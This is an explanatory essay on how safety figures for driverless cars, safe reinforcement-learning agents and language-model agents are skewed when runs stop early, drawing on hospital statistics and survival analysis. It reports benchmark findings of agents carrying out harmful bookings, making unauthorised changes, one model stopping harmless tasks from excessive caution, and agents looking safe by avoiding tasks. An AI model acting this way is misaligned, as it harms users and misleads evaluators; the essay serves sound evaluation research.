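California now requires reports of stopped driverless cars as well, but the federal government requires them only if there is a crash. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the agency's reporting order, last amended in 2025, as covering alleged crashes. Before the order, the agency learned of crashes involving automated cars haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that volunteered the information. The order leaves the agency to learn of stoppages without a crash in much the same way.

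California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's new reports, which work as follows:

| Subject of the report | Test fleets | Commercial fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilised driverless cars | monthly | quarterly |
| System failures that made a person take over | monthly | quarterly |
| Miles driven by each car | monthly | quarterly |
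| Crashes | copy of the federal report | copy of the federal report |

The California DMV defines an immobilisation as "a stop on a public road in an active travel lane" after which the driverless car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. The company must report how long the car stood there, how it was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. It must also report whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres.

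Because the same set of reports includes mileage, the DMV can calculate immobilisations per million miles, which should be reported alongside the crash rate. More than half of Waymo's driverless miles are in California, so if thousands of its trips a week were ending with the car stuck in a traffic lane, the reports should show it.

The definition seems to exclude a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on after advice from a remote assistant, because nobody has retrieved or driven it. (The reporting form makes this less clear, since it lists a command from a remote assistant as a way to clear a car from the lane.) A company can therefore lower its count by having remote staff restart cars quickly, which is good for traffic, or by pressing staff to restart cars that should stay put.

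Driverless car companies still keep secret how often their remote staff step in. Senator Edward Markey asked them, and told NHTSA in March that they had refused to disclose it (Markey, 2026). California's new rules require companies to have staff who can respond to emergency workers within 30 seconds. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, urged the DMV to collect monthly figures on how many calls from emergency workers connect in time and how many take more than a minute or two.

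## Where else do safety figures improve because someone withdraws?

The same error occurs in hospital statistics, experiments with learning robots and tests of language models. When evaluators count harm only while a task continues, stopping early lowers the count. If stopping is also more likely when harm is near, the rate per day or per kilometre is too low as well. CARLA competitors who stopped after a fixed distance mainly lowered their count, whereas a car that breaks down at the entrance to every difficult junction lowers both its count and its rate.

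### Patients who leave a study early

When a patient drops out of a medical study, researchers know how long that patient went without the outcome, but not what happened next. Statisticians call such a patient censored. The standard Kaplan–Meier method uses each patient's data until they leave. For each period, it calculates the share of patients still in the study who avoid the outcome, then multiplies these shares. Evaluators could treat the distance to an agent's first infraction in the same way. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* explains that the method assumes patients who leave have the same later risk as comparable patients who stay. When the risks differ, statisticians call the censoring informative.

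Suppose a study follows 100 patients for two months. Ten die in the first month, and 20 of the survivors then drop out. Seven of the remaining 70 die in the second month. The method estimates survival at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 19% mortality. The true figure depends on how many of the 20 who left also died in the second month.

| Why the 20 patients left | Deaths among them in month 2 | True mortality | Estimate |
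|---|---|---|---|
| They had recovered | 0 | 17% | 19% |
| Unrelated to their health | 2 | 19% | 19% |
| They were getting worse | 10 | 27% | 19% |

One remedy gives extra weight to patients who stayed but resemble those who left. In the last row, suppose the records show that 30 patients were getting worse after the first month. Twenty of them left, and five of the ten who stayed died. Each of those ten now counts three times, so their five deaths count as 15. Adding the other two deaths in the second month and the ten in the first gives 27, the true figure. But if all 30 had left, there would be nobody to reweight. Similarly, if a driving agent always breaks down before merging onto a highway, there are no merges to reweight.

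Side effects can also cause informative censoring. *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma* examines a cancer trial in which one group received a drug before and after surgery and the other only after. It estimates that 17.5% of the first group and 11.9% of the second dropped out of the data within six months. If side effects drove out the frailest patients, who were also the most likely to relapse, the trial overstated the benefit of starting early. But the difference is only eight patients and could be due to chance.

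Some events make the outcome impossible rather than hide it, and statisticians call these competing events. For example, a patient who dies of cancer can't later have a heart attack, so a drug that caused fatal cancers could lower the number of heart attacks.

Suppose five patients receive an artificial hip. One dies after three years, another's implant fails after five, and the other three have no problems for ten years. Kaplan–Meier treats the death as a dropout and estimates the risk of failure as one in four, because four patients remained when the implant failed. But only one patient in five needed another operation. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* uses a similar example to show that Kaplan–Meier overestimates the risk when deaths are common.

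For a driving agent, a breakdown is a competing event because it ends the drive before later collisions can happen. A city that wants to predict next year's collisions should count only those that happen, even though breakdowns prevent others. A developer who is about to fix the breakdowns needs to know how the car would do if it kept going, and can't learn that from the low collision count.

### Deaths counted only until discharge

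Many countries judge hospitals by how many patients die there. A hospital can improve this figure by sending patients home early, because the figure excludes deaths after discharge. Researchers can measure the effect in Norway, where every resident has an identification number that links hospital records to the register of deaths. *Comparing hospital mortality* (Kristoffersen, Helgeland and colleagues, 2012) used these records to compare two ways of counting deaths in about 136,000 cases from 1997 to 2001.

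| | Heart attack | Stroke | Hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital within 30 days | 16.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Deaths anywhere within 30 days | 18.6% | 17.4% | 7.6% |
| Share of 30-day deaths that occurred outside hospital | 11% | 17% | 51% |
| Hospitals that moved more than ten places in the ranking | 14% | 17% | 42% |

Counting only deaths in hospital missed half the deaths among hip fracture patients. Fourteen hospitals had unusually high mortality when the researchers counted deaths anywhere, but nine of them no longer stood out when the count included only deaths in hospital.

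Hospitals with shorter stays also tended to have more hip-fracture deaths within 30 days (a rank correlation of −0.54), but length of stay had almost no correlation with the count of deaths in hospital (−0.02). This doesn't prove that early discharge caused the deaths, because the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the stage of the disease, but hospitals with short stays may differ in other ways. Anyone who relied on the count of deaths in hospital, however, would have had no reason to investigate.

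The United States has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Comparison of hospital risk-standardized mortality rates*, Drye, Normand and colleagues (2012) studied Medicare patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia at more than 3,000 hospitals. Counting deaths within 30 days instead of until discharge changed the performance category of 8% to 15% of hospitals, depending on the condition. They concluded that counting only deaths before discharge favours hospitals with shorter stays.

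Discharge can also distort a trend in hospital deaths. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) covers 7.8 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2014. Among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the share who died in hospital fell by 3.3% a year, while the share discharged to hospices, which care for dying patients, rose by 6.3% a year. With the two outcomes combined, the decline was 1.3% a year and no longer statistically significant.

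In 2014, 15.0% of sepsis patients died in hospital and 6.2% went to a hospice. Projecting the trends back from those figures suggests hospital deaths fell by about 2.7 percentage points over the five years, while hospice discharges rose by about 1.6. More than half of the apparent improvement could therefore be a change in where patients died. This could happen without anyone manipulating the figures, since many dying patients prefer a hospice.

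Withdrawals can bias a figure in both directions at once. *Informative Censoring* describes how New York hospitals moved dying COVID-19 patients to hospices and recovering ones to temporary sites, such as a convention centre, in the spring of 2020. News of later deaths didn't always reach the first hospital. Researchers can't tell whether a hospital's recorded death rate was too high or too low without knowing how many patients left by each route.

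The usual remedy is to follow every patient for a fixed time, even after discharge. This works because a register can record deaths that happen outside the hospital. Driving evaluations can't do the same, because a car that stops early never drives the rest of its route, so there are no later infractions to count.

### Robots that avoid the hazard by avoiding the task

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, called cost, below a limit. An agent can meet the limit by becoming skilful or by doing very little. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compares its new training method with ten others on Safety Gymnasium, a set of tasks for simulated robots. In one task, a small car earns reward for approaching a series of goals and incurs cost when it touches hazards. The paper sets the cost limit to zero for all the existing methods.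 The table shows seven of the eleven methods, in order of reward.

| Training method | Reward | Cost | Cost per point of reward | Runs without any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 6.1 | 110 | 18 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.0 | 86 | 14 | 27% |
| PPO-Lag | 2.6 | 54 | 21 | 45% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 | 9 | 66% |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.29 | 16 | 55 | 75% |
| CPO | −0.89 | 13 | – | 82% |
| C-TRPO | −2.1 | 8.5 | – | 89% |

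The robots become safer and less useful from top to bottom. TRPO-Lag has a slightly lower cost than SB-TRPO, but it earns so little reward that its cost per point of reward is about six times SB-TRPO's. This ratio is rough because TRPO-Lag's reward varies a lot between training runs. A car that never moved would earn nothing and, if it started clear of the hazards, would touch none of them, so it would have a better safety figure than all eleven methods. The negative rewards suggest that the bottom two cars mostly moved away from their goals.

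Dividing the cost by time wouldn't reveal that a robot had kept it low by staying idle. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) notes that runs of these navigation tasks always continue to the time limit, so an idle robot is observed for as long as a busy one. The cost should be compared with how much of the task the robot attempted.

Another task puts a one-legged hopping robot under a speed limit. C-TRPO kept to the limit almost perfectly but earned a reward of only 4.2, compared with 880 for CPO. A run ends when the robot falls, and in the usual version of the task the robot earns about one point for each time step it stays upright. C-TRPO's robot probably fell within a few time steps, so it had little chance to break the speed limit.

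Wagner and colleagues explain why some methods learn to avoid the task. In their toy example, an agent can move on to a second situation, where one action is safe and earns a reward and the other sometimes causes harm. The best policy is to move on and choose the safe action. But an untrained agent sometimes picks the harmful action, so at first moving on leads to harm. When CPO can't meet the cost limit, it reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. In the example, it never makes the agent more likely to move on, even after the agent has learned which action is safe.

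*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera-like images, shows the same trade-off between safety and reward. PPOLag, a method that raises the penalty for safety violations when the agent exceeds its limit on them, stayed close to the limit but often earned the lowest reward. Tightening the limit lowered its reward further.

Some training methods build in withdrawal by ending a run once its cost passes a limit. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that the costs recorded for these methods are therefore sometimes exactly 25.00, the limit in its tests. That figure reflects when the run ended and is weak evidence of how much harm the agent would have done by continuing.

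Wagner and colleagues score both goals together by averaging the reward over all runs and counting it as zero in any run with a violation. An idle car then scores zero. The combined score still isn't enough on its own, because FOCOPS scores higher than SB-TRPO on the car task (1.6 against 1.4) despite violations in 73% of its runs. They also report the share of violation-free runs, which shows this difference.

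### Language-model agents that cannot finish

An AI agent may avoid making dangerous bookings only because it can't operate the booking website. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, separate this kind of safety from good judgement by giving each agent two versions of an office task. In one task, an agent books a spa session for a client. One page says the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The harmless version changes only the tub's temperature, to 32 °C. The last column of the table averages the share of harmful bookings avoided and the share of harmless tasks finished, much like decision accuracy in the corridor tests for cars.

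| Agent | Carried out the harm | Finished the harmless version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 99.6% | 54% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 82.2% | 98.7% | 58% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 45.8% | 60.0% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high effort | 17.5% | 93.0% | 88% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 83.6% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high effort | 0.2% | 24.2% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 78.4% | 89% |

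UI-TARS did harm about half as often as OpenCUA, another agent trained to operate computers, but it also failed four in ten harmless tasks. Dividing each agent's harm rate by its completion rate gives 76% for UI-TARS and 83% for OpenCUA, so most of the gap disappears.

This division assumes that an agent is equally able to finish both versions of a task. The assumption is reasonable here because the versions differ in only one fact, but it doesn't hold everywhere. *SafeArena* (2025), which matches safe and harmful web tasks less closely, found that two models completed more of the harmful tasks than of the safe ones.

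GPT-6.1-sol had a nearly perfect safety figure at high effort, mostly because it got stuck and ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute its low harm rate to not finishing tasks rather than refusing them. At low effort it did harm more often but finished over three times as many harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never ran out of steps, but it stopped without finishing in 21% of harmless tasks, out of excessive caution rather than inability.

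DeepSeek's results are better evidence of judgement. Turning on its reasoning cut harm from 70.9% to 17.5%, but its completion of harmless tasks barely changed, from 94.4% to 93.0%, so inability to finish tasks can't explain the improvement.

The average also has a weakness, which is that it weights both errors equally. That is hard to defend when one error leaves a booking unmade and the other might injure someone. The average puts DeepSeek within two points of GPT-6.1-sol at low effort, although DeepSeek carried out the harm almost five times as often.

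Agents can fail a task and still do harm, as the cars with disrupted cameras often did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 office tasks and recorded changes that the user hadn't authorised. Agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Both happened in 11.4% of runs, so agents made unauthorised changes in 13% of successful runs and about 35% of failed ones.

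This matters for benchmarks that score harm and completion jointly. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, splits completed tasks into harmful and safe successes:

$$\text{task accuracy} = \text{harmful success rate} + \text{safe success rate}$$

An agent that never acts gets zero on all three. An agent that does harm and then fails the task also has a harmful success rate of zero. On the office tasks above, such a measure would exclude a quarter of the damaging runs. The effect is small on *VeriHarm-Bench* itself, where agents complete over 95% of tasks on average. The benchmark also reports harm regardless of completion.

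*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting three figures separately: violations in risky situations, tasks completed safely in those situations, and tasks completed in harmless ones. By contrast, *LiveClawBench* (2026) subtracts points for violations from the credit for completing tasks. Kimi-K2.7-Code, the most capable model it tested, has a safety score of 51.3, which could therefore reflect either frequent violations or unfinished work, just as a low driving score could.

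### Error among the questions a system answers

A system that may decline to answer can lower its error rate by answering only easy questions. Researchers therefore report two numbers. If a system gets $C$ of $N$ questions right, gets $E$ wrong and declines the rest, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that always declines has zero coverage and an undefined risk, just as a car that never moves has no infraction rate. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline, given the penalties for errors and for declining.

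Most systems attach a confidence score to each answer and decline to answer if the score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a common summary, where smaller is better.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows what the curve adds by comparing two confidence scores for the model Qwen-7B on school science questions. One score came from the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and the other from asking the model to check that answer.

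| Confidence score | Error when answering 80% of questions | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 36.9% | 0.9% |
| Self-check | 27.1% | 46.3% |

A user who tolerates 10% errors gets answers to almost no questions with the first score and to nearly half with the second. But on a test of common misconceptions, the self-check reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5% when the model answered 80% of the questions, and two other models did worse with it.

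A model trained to decline questions usually has no adjustable threshold, so it yields a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) proposes adjusting the other system's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then comparing their errors. The earlier estimate of what CarLLaVA would have scored at Kyber-E2E's distance used the same logic. Results at very low coverage, like those from very short drives, need caution. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting a risk based on fewer than 50 answers.

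To choose a point on the curve, someone has to decide how bad an error is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a right answer $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one $-\tau$ points and a declined question none, which makes the average score

$$U = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau)$$

Qwen-7B with its self-check scores about the same (0.18) whether it answers 80% of questions or 46%, if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains ($\tau = 0.5$). If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right answer gains ($\tau = 0.8$), it scores −0.06 when it answers 80% and 0.05 when it answers 46%. Unlike CARLA's driving score, this score can fall below zero, so a reckless system can score lower than one that never answers.

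### When declining is the right result

The comparison with driving has limits. A system that declines one question can still answer the next, but a car that stops for good cannot finish its route. Declining a trivia question may also do almost no harm, because the person can look up the answer, while a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance.

Coverage also counts every refusal as lost work, which is wrong when the request is harmful. In one set of *SEAM* runs on the harmful tasks, DeepSeek stopped and asked the user 52% of the time and booked a safe alternative 9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues count neither as harm, and two human annotators agreed that a careful assistant wouldn't have made the bookings as requested. Asking can also be right when nobody is in danger. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models acted on 39% of the deliberately ambiguous tasks when they should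 have asked what the user meant.

Coverage is therefore a fair measure of usefulness only for requests that the system should answer, and someone has to label those before the test. Refusing any other request should count as a success, provided the system completes the harmless version of the same task. The harmless version serves the same purpose as the open corridors in the driving tests.

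## How should infractions be reported when runs end early?

Evaluators should publish infraction figures with the distance driven and the reason each run ended. They should also compare agents on the stretches of road they both drove, and say how much the undriven road could change the result. They need only a log of where each infraction happened and where each run stopped.

In a hypothetical test, two agents drive the same eight routes, each 5 km long. Agent A finishes all eight and agent B finishes three. Every infraction is a collision with another vehicle.

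| Route | A's infractions at | B's infractions at | B drove | How B's run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 km | – | 3.0 km | blocked |
| 2 | – | 1.2 km | 5.0 km | finished |
| 3 | 3.6 and 4.4 km | – | 2.5 km | blocked |
| 4 | 0.8 km | 0.6 km | 5.0 km | finished |
| 5 | 3.2 km | 1.8 km | 2.0 km | left the route |
| 6 | – | – | 5.0 km | finished |
| 7 | 2.2 and 3.8 km | – | 1.0 km | software error |
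| 8 | 3.1 km | 2.4 km | 3.5 km | blocked |

### Distance and endings

The usual summary figures, with scores under the Leaderboard 2.1 formula, are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 100% | 67.5% |
| Distance driven | 40 km | 27 km |
| Infractions | 8 | 4 |
| Infractions per route | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Infractions per km | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Infraction score | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Driving score | 65 | 52 |

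B looks safer on every infraction figure. The top two rows show that it also had fewer chances to commit infractions, but not whether the road it didn't reach was hard.

Sometimes route completion is enough to settle the matter. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *WZPlanner*, tested agents on 228 CARLA routes through roadworks. Their own agent, with a camera and a laser scanner, completed 87% of the distance with 47 collisions. SimLingo completed 74% with 71 collisions, and TF++ completed 49% with 261. The agent with the fewest collisions also drove furthest, so lower exposure can't explain its lead. (Part of the credit may belong to a separate rule that slowed the car when a laser scanner detected an obstacle.)

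Evaluators also have to decide which runs to count. Sahu and colleagues keep every run that ended because the agent got blocked, left the route or crashed. They repeat a run, with the same settings and random seed, only if the simulator or the test software failed. Discarding unfinished runs would be a serious mistake. In the invented test, it would leave B with three routes, a route completion of 100% and 0.13 infractions per kilometre, which are better than its figures in the table.

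The rule works only if someone correctly decides whose software failed. B's error on route 7 counts against B if its own code crashed, but not if the simulator did. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of repeated runs and the reasons for them. In the roadworks test, 17 of the 228 routes at first lacked a valid result for at least one agent. Filling these gaps raised SimLingo's driving score from 59.3 to 60.5 and changed the other agents' scores by at most 0.2, so the decision made little difference to the scores in that test.

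Counting endings by cause helps developers see what to fix. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models can make simple turns. On Odyssey, a simulator built from recordings of real streets, six released models failed to reach 161 of their scored turns. In 114 cases the simulator had already ended the drive because the car left its route, in 15 the time ran out, and in 32 the car arrived too late for the turn to count. But you can't tell from the cause alone whether a stop was wrong. A log entry of "blocked" looks the same whether the road was open or closed, so measuring decision accuracy requires labelled examples of both.

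### Splitting infractions by kind

Separating kinds of infraction helps to locate a fault, but it doesn't correct for unfinished runs. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) reports two infraction rates for versions of the agent BevAD on Bench2Drive. The static rate covers steering faults, such as hitting fixed objects or leaving the lane. The dynamic rate covers faults in responding to traffic and signals, such as hitting another road user or running a red light. When the agent planned its path and speed separately, the static rate fell from 0.185 to 0.055 per route, while the dynamic rate fell only from 0.505 to 0.447. A combined rate would not have shown that the change mainly improved steering.

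However, both rates divide by the number of routes, so a car that stops before the hazard adds a route without adding an infraction. This could affect another comparison by Holtz and colleagues. A version that generates its plan by diffusion had a dynamic rate of 0.423, against 0.447 for a version that predicts a single plan directly, but it also completed 1.6% less of the distance. They explain that it was less prone to committing an infraction to make progress.

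Over 220 routes, the difference between 0.447 and 0.423 infractions per route is about five infractions. The lost distance equals getting stuck halfway on seven more routes, and if the car committed no infractions on those seven, they could account for the whole difference. Dividing by kilometres would barely help, since it would change the rate by only 1.6%. Each of these routes has one staged hazard, so the number of hazards the car reached is a better denominator.

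### Comparing agents on the same road

For each route, the evaluator ignores everything after the point where the first of the two agents stopped. In the invented test, this leaves the 27 km that B drove.

| | Road both agents drove (27 km) | Road only A drove (13 km) |
|---|---|---|
| A's infractions | 2 (0.07 per km) | 6 (0.46 per km) |
| B's infractions | 4 (0.15 per km) | – |

The ranking reverses when the agents are compared on the same road, where B had twice as many infractions as A. B's overall rate was lower because it did not drive the stretches where A had most of its infractions. The normalised driving score does not show this, because it adjusts for how far an agent drove but not for how hard the road was.

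The comparison leaves out a third of A's driving and three quarters of its infractions. It also doesn't show how B would handle the harder road, which may be what a buyer most wants to know. And it rests on only six infractions, which two equally safe agents would split four to two or more unevenly about 69% of the time.

Comparing agents only on the turns they all reached discards more data with each agent added. Odyssey has 113 turns, but only 46 were reached by all seven models in the study by Gao and colleagues. The researchers' own model came first on the full set, passing 56% of its scored turns. On the 46 shared turns it passed 47% and came fifth, behind a model called garage at 57%, although none of the differences was statistically clear. Its lead on the full set came mostly from reaching junctions that the others never reached, which is an advantage for a passenger but isn't evidence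 of better turning.

Evaluators can also give agents the same hazards by starting each car just before them. On HUGSIM, another simulator built from recordings, full drives ended before the car reached 38% to 53% of the 99 turns, depending on the model. Gao and colleagues therefore started the cars a short distance before each turn, from eight slightly different positions or speeds. When they compared these runs with full drives, the outcomes matched in 316 of 363 cases, and the average pass rate was the same. On Odyssey, the outcomes matched in only 9 of 12 cases, so they did not use the method there. Even where the method works, it credits an agent for handling a turn that it might never reach by itself.

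### Distance to the first infraction

Evaluators can plot the share of runs still free of infractions at each distance to show where first infractions occur. They can calculate this curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, treating a run that stops without an infraction like a patient who leaves a study. *survAIval* (2023) applied survival analysis to driving in CARLA.

B's first infraction comes at 0.6 km on one of eight runs, so the share of runs without an infraction falls to 7/8, or 88%. The run on route 7 ends at 1.0 km without an infraction, which leaves six clean runs. One of them has an infraction at 1.2 km, so the share falls to 88% × 5/6, or 73%. Two more infractions bring it to 44%.

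| Distance | A's runs without an infraction | B's runs without an infraction (estimate) | B's clean runs that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| 2 km | 88% | 58% | 4 |
| 3 km | 75% | 44% | 1 |
| 4 km | 25% | 44% | 1 |
| 5 km | 25% | 44% | finished |

A does better up to 3 km. The curves then cross and B appears to be ahead at the finish, but B's figure beyond 3 km comes from a single run, on a route where A also had no infractions. B tended to stop before the hard stretches, which is informative censoring, and the method can't correct for it. The evaluator should print the number of remaining runs beside the curve and end the curve where only a few are left.

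In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) plot a curve of this kind for collisions on Bench2Drive. They compare a camera-based agent with a version that receives stored impressions of earlier drives instead of current images, and the gap between the two widens with distance. They plot distance rather than time so that slow driving isn't rewarded. They do not make clear whether a run that ends early without a collision continues to count as collision-free. In the invented test, counting such runs that way would raise B's final figure from 44% to 50%.

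The curve ignores everything after the first infraction, so an agent that scrapes one car looks the same as one that goes on to hit ten. It also depends on which events count. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) stops scoring a run at the first collision, off-road event or deviation, and reports progress beside the share of runs with an at-fault collision. If a car leaves the road early, any later collision is left out of that share. A curve for collisions alone would miss the same collisions, so evaluators should also publish one for all infractions together.

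### Best and worst cases for the undriven road

B stopped without an infraction on routes 1, 3 and 7, so we don't know whether it would have finished them cleanly. In the best case, it would have finished all three cleanly, which with route 6 makes four clean routes out of eight, or 50%. In the worst case, it would have had an infraction on each, leaving only route 6 clean, or 12.5%. A's figure of 25% lies between these bounds, so we can't tell from them which agent is better.

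Two familiar statistics give these bounds. The success rate is B's worst case because it counts every unfinished route as a failure, and the share of runs without a recorded infraction is B's best case. Reporting both lets readers see how much of the result depends on unfinished runs.

An infraction count has no such upper bound, because B could have crashed any number of times on the missing 13 km. It is more useful to work out how many infractions would change the ranking. B had 4 and A had 8, so B would need fewer than 4 on the missing road to end with a lower total, whereas A had 6 there. B would therefore have to be clearly safer than A on the hard road, after having twice as many infractions on the easier road. That is possible, but stating the threshold lets readers judge how likely it is.

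Bounds can be narrow enough to be informative. On Odyssey, Gao and colleagues count unreached turns as failures, which makes their pass rates lower bounds. Their own model failed to reach only 1% of its turns, so its pass rate could hardly rise above 57%. The garage model passed 41% and failed to reach 16%. Even if it had passed all of those, it would only have matched their model. These bounds don't account for chance, since a different set of turns could have given different pass rates.

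### How much does a clean run prove?

If infractions happen at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the probability of driving $d$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda d}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean drive would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda d} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{d} \approx \frac{3}{d}$$

| Distance without an infraction | 95% upper limit per km |
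|---|---|
| 3 metres (TransFuser's shortest disrupted run) | 1,000 |
| 150 metres (one Bench2Drive route) | 20 |
| 1 km (B on route 7) | 3 |
| 10.3 km (an average Leaderboard 2.0 test route) | 0.3 |
| 33 km (all 220 Bench2Drive routes) | 0.09 |

B drove a kilometre of route 7 without an infraction, but its true infraction rate could still be as high as 15 times A's. Even if a system completed all of Bench2Drive without an infraction, its true rate could still be as high as one every 11 km. Human drivers have one injury crash about every 256,000 miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive some 770,000 miles without one to show that it was at least as safe.

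The rule applies only to runs chosen before anyone knew the results, so an evaluator can't pick out B's four clean runs and calculate a limit from their combined 11.5 km. The rule also assumes that the road ahead resembles the road already driven, so a limit calculated from clean kilometres on an empty road doesn't apply to merges.

When infractions have occurred, a standard interval for random counts replaces the rule. The interval runs from 0.09 to 0.39 per kilometre for A and from 0.04 to 0.38 for B. These ranges overlap almost completely, so B's lower rate would be weak evidence even if B had finished every route.

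### Repeated runs and whole routes

Those intervals treat infractions as independent, but infractions cluster. One difficult merge can cause several collisions, as in TransFuser's results on Longest6. Resampling whole routes accounts for this clustering. The evaluator draws eight routes at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the agents. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval.

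On the road that both agents drove, B had one more infraction than A on routes 2 and 5 and the same number on the other six. B's excess is therefore two, and resampling gives an interval from zero to five. The interval includes zero, so the agents may be equally safe. However, eight routes are too few for a reliable interval. This one can't extend below zero because resampling only reuses the observed differences, and B never had fewer infractions than A on any of these routes.

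Published tests have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Sahu and colleagues ran each roadworks layout in three kinds of weather and kept the three runs together when resampling the 64 layouts. Their agent's driving score was 5.0 points higher than SimLingo's, but the interval ran from −2.9 to 13.0, too wide to rank the two. Gao and colleagues had nearly 800 starts per model on HUGSIM, but from only 21 scenes. When they resampled scenes, 4 of the 21 pairs of models differed clearly.

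Repeating each route with new random seeds addresses a separate source of error, because the same agent can do well on one attempt and badly on the next. A version of BevAD trained on fewer routes had a mean success rate of 55.3% on Bench2Drive, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points over three seeds. Sahu and colleagues made one attempt per route, so they can't separate this variation from differences between layouts. In the invented test, three seeds would give agent B 24 runs but only eight routes, and all three runs of a route should stay together in the resampling. If B's software gets blocked before the same merge every time, running more seeds would give a more precise estimate of how often it stops there, but no information about how it merges.
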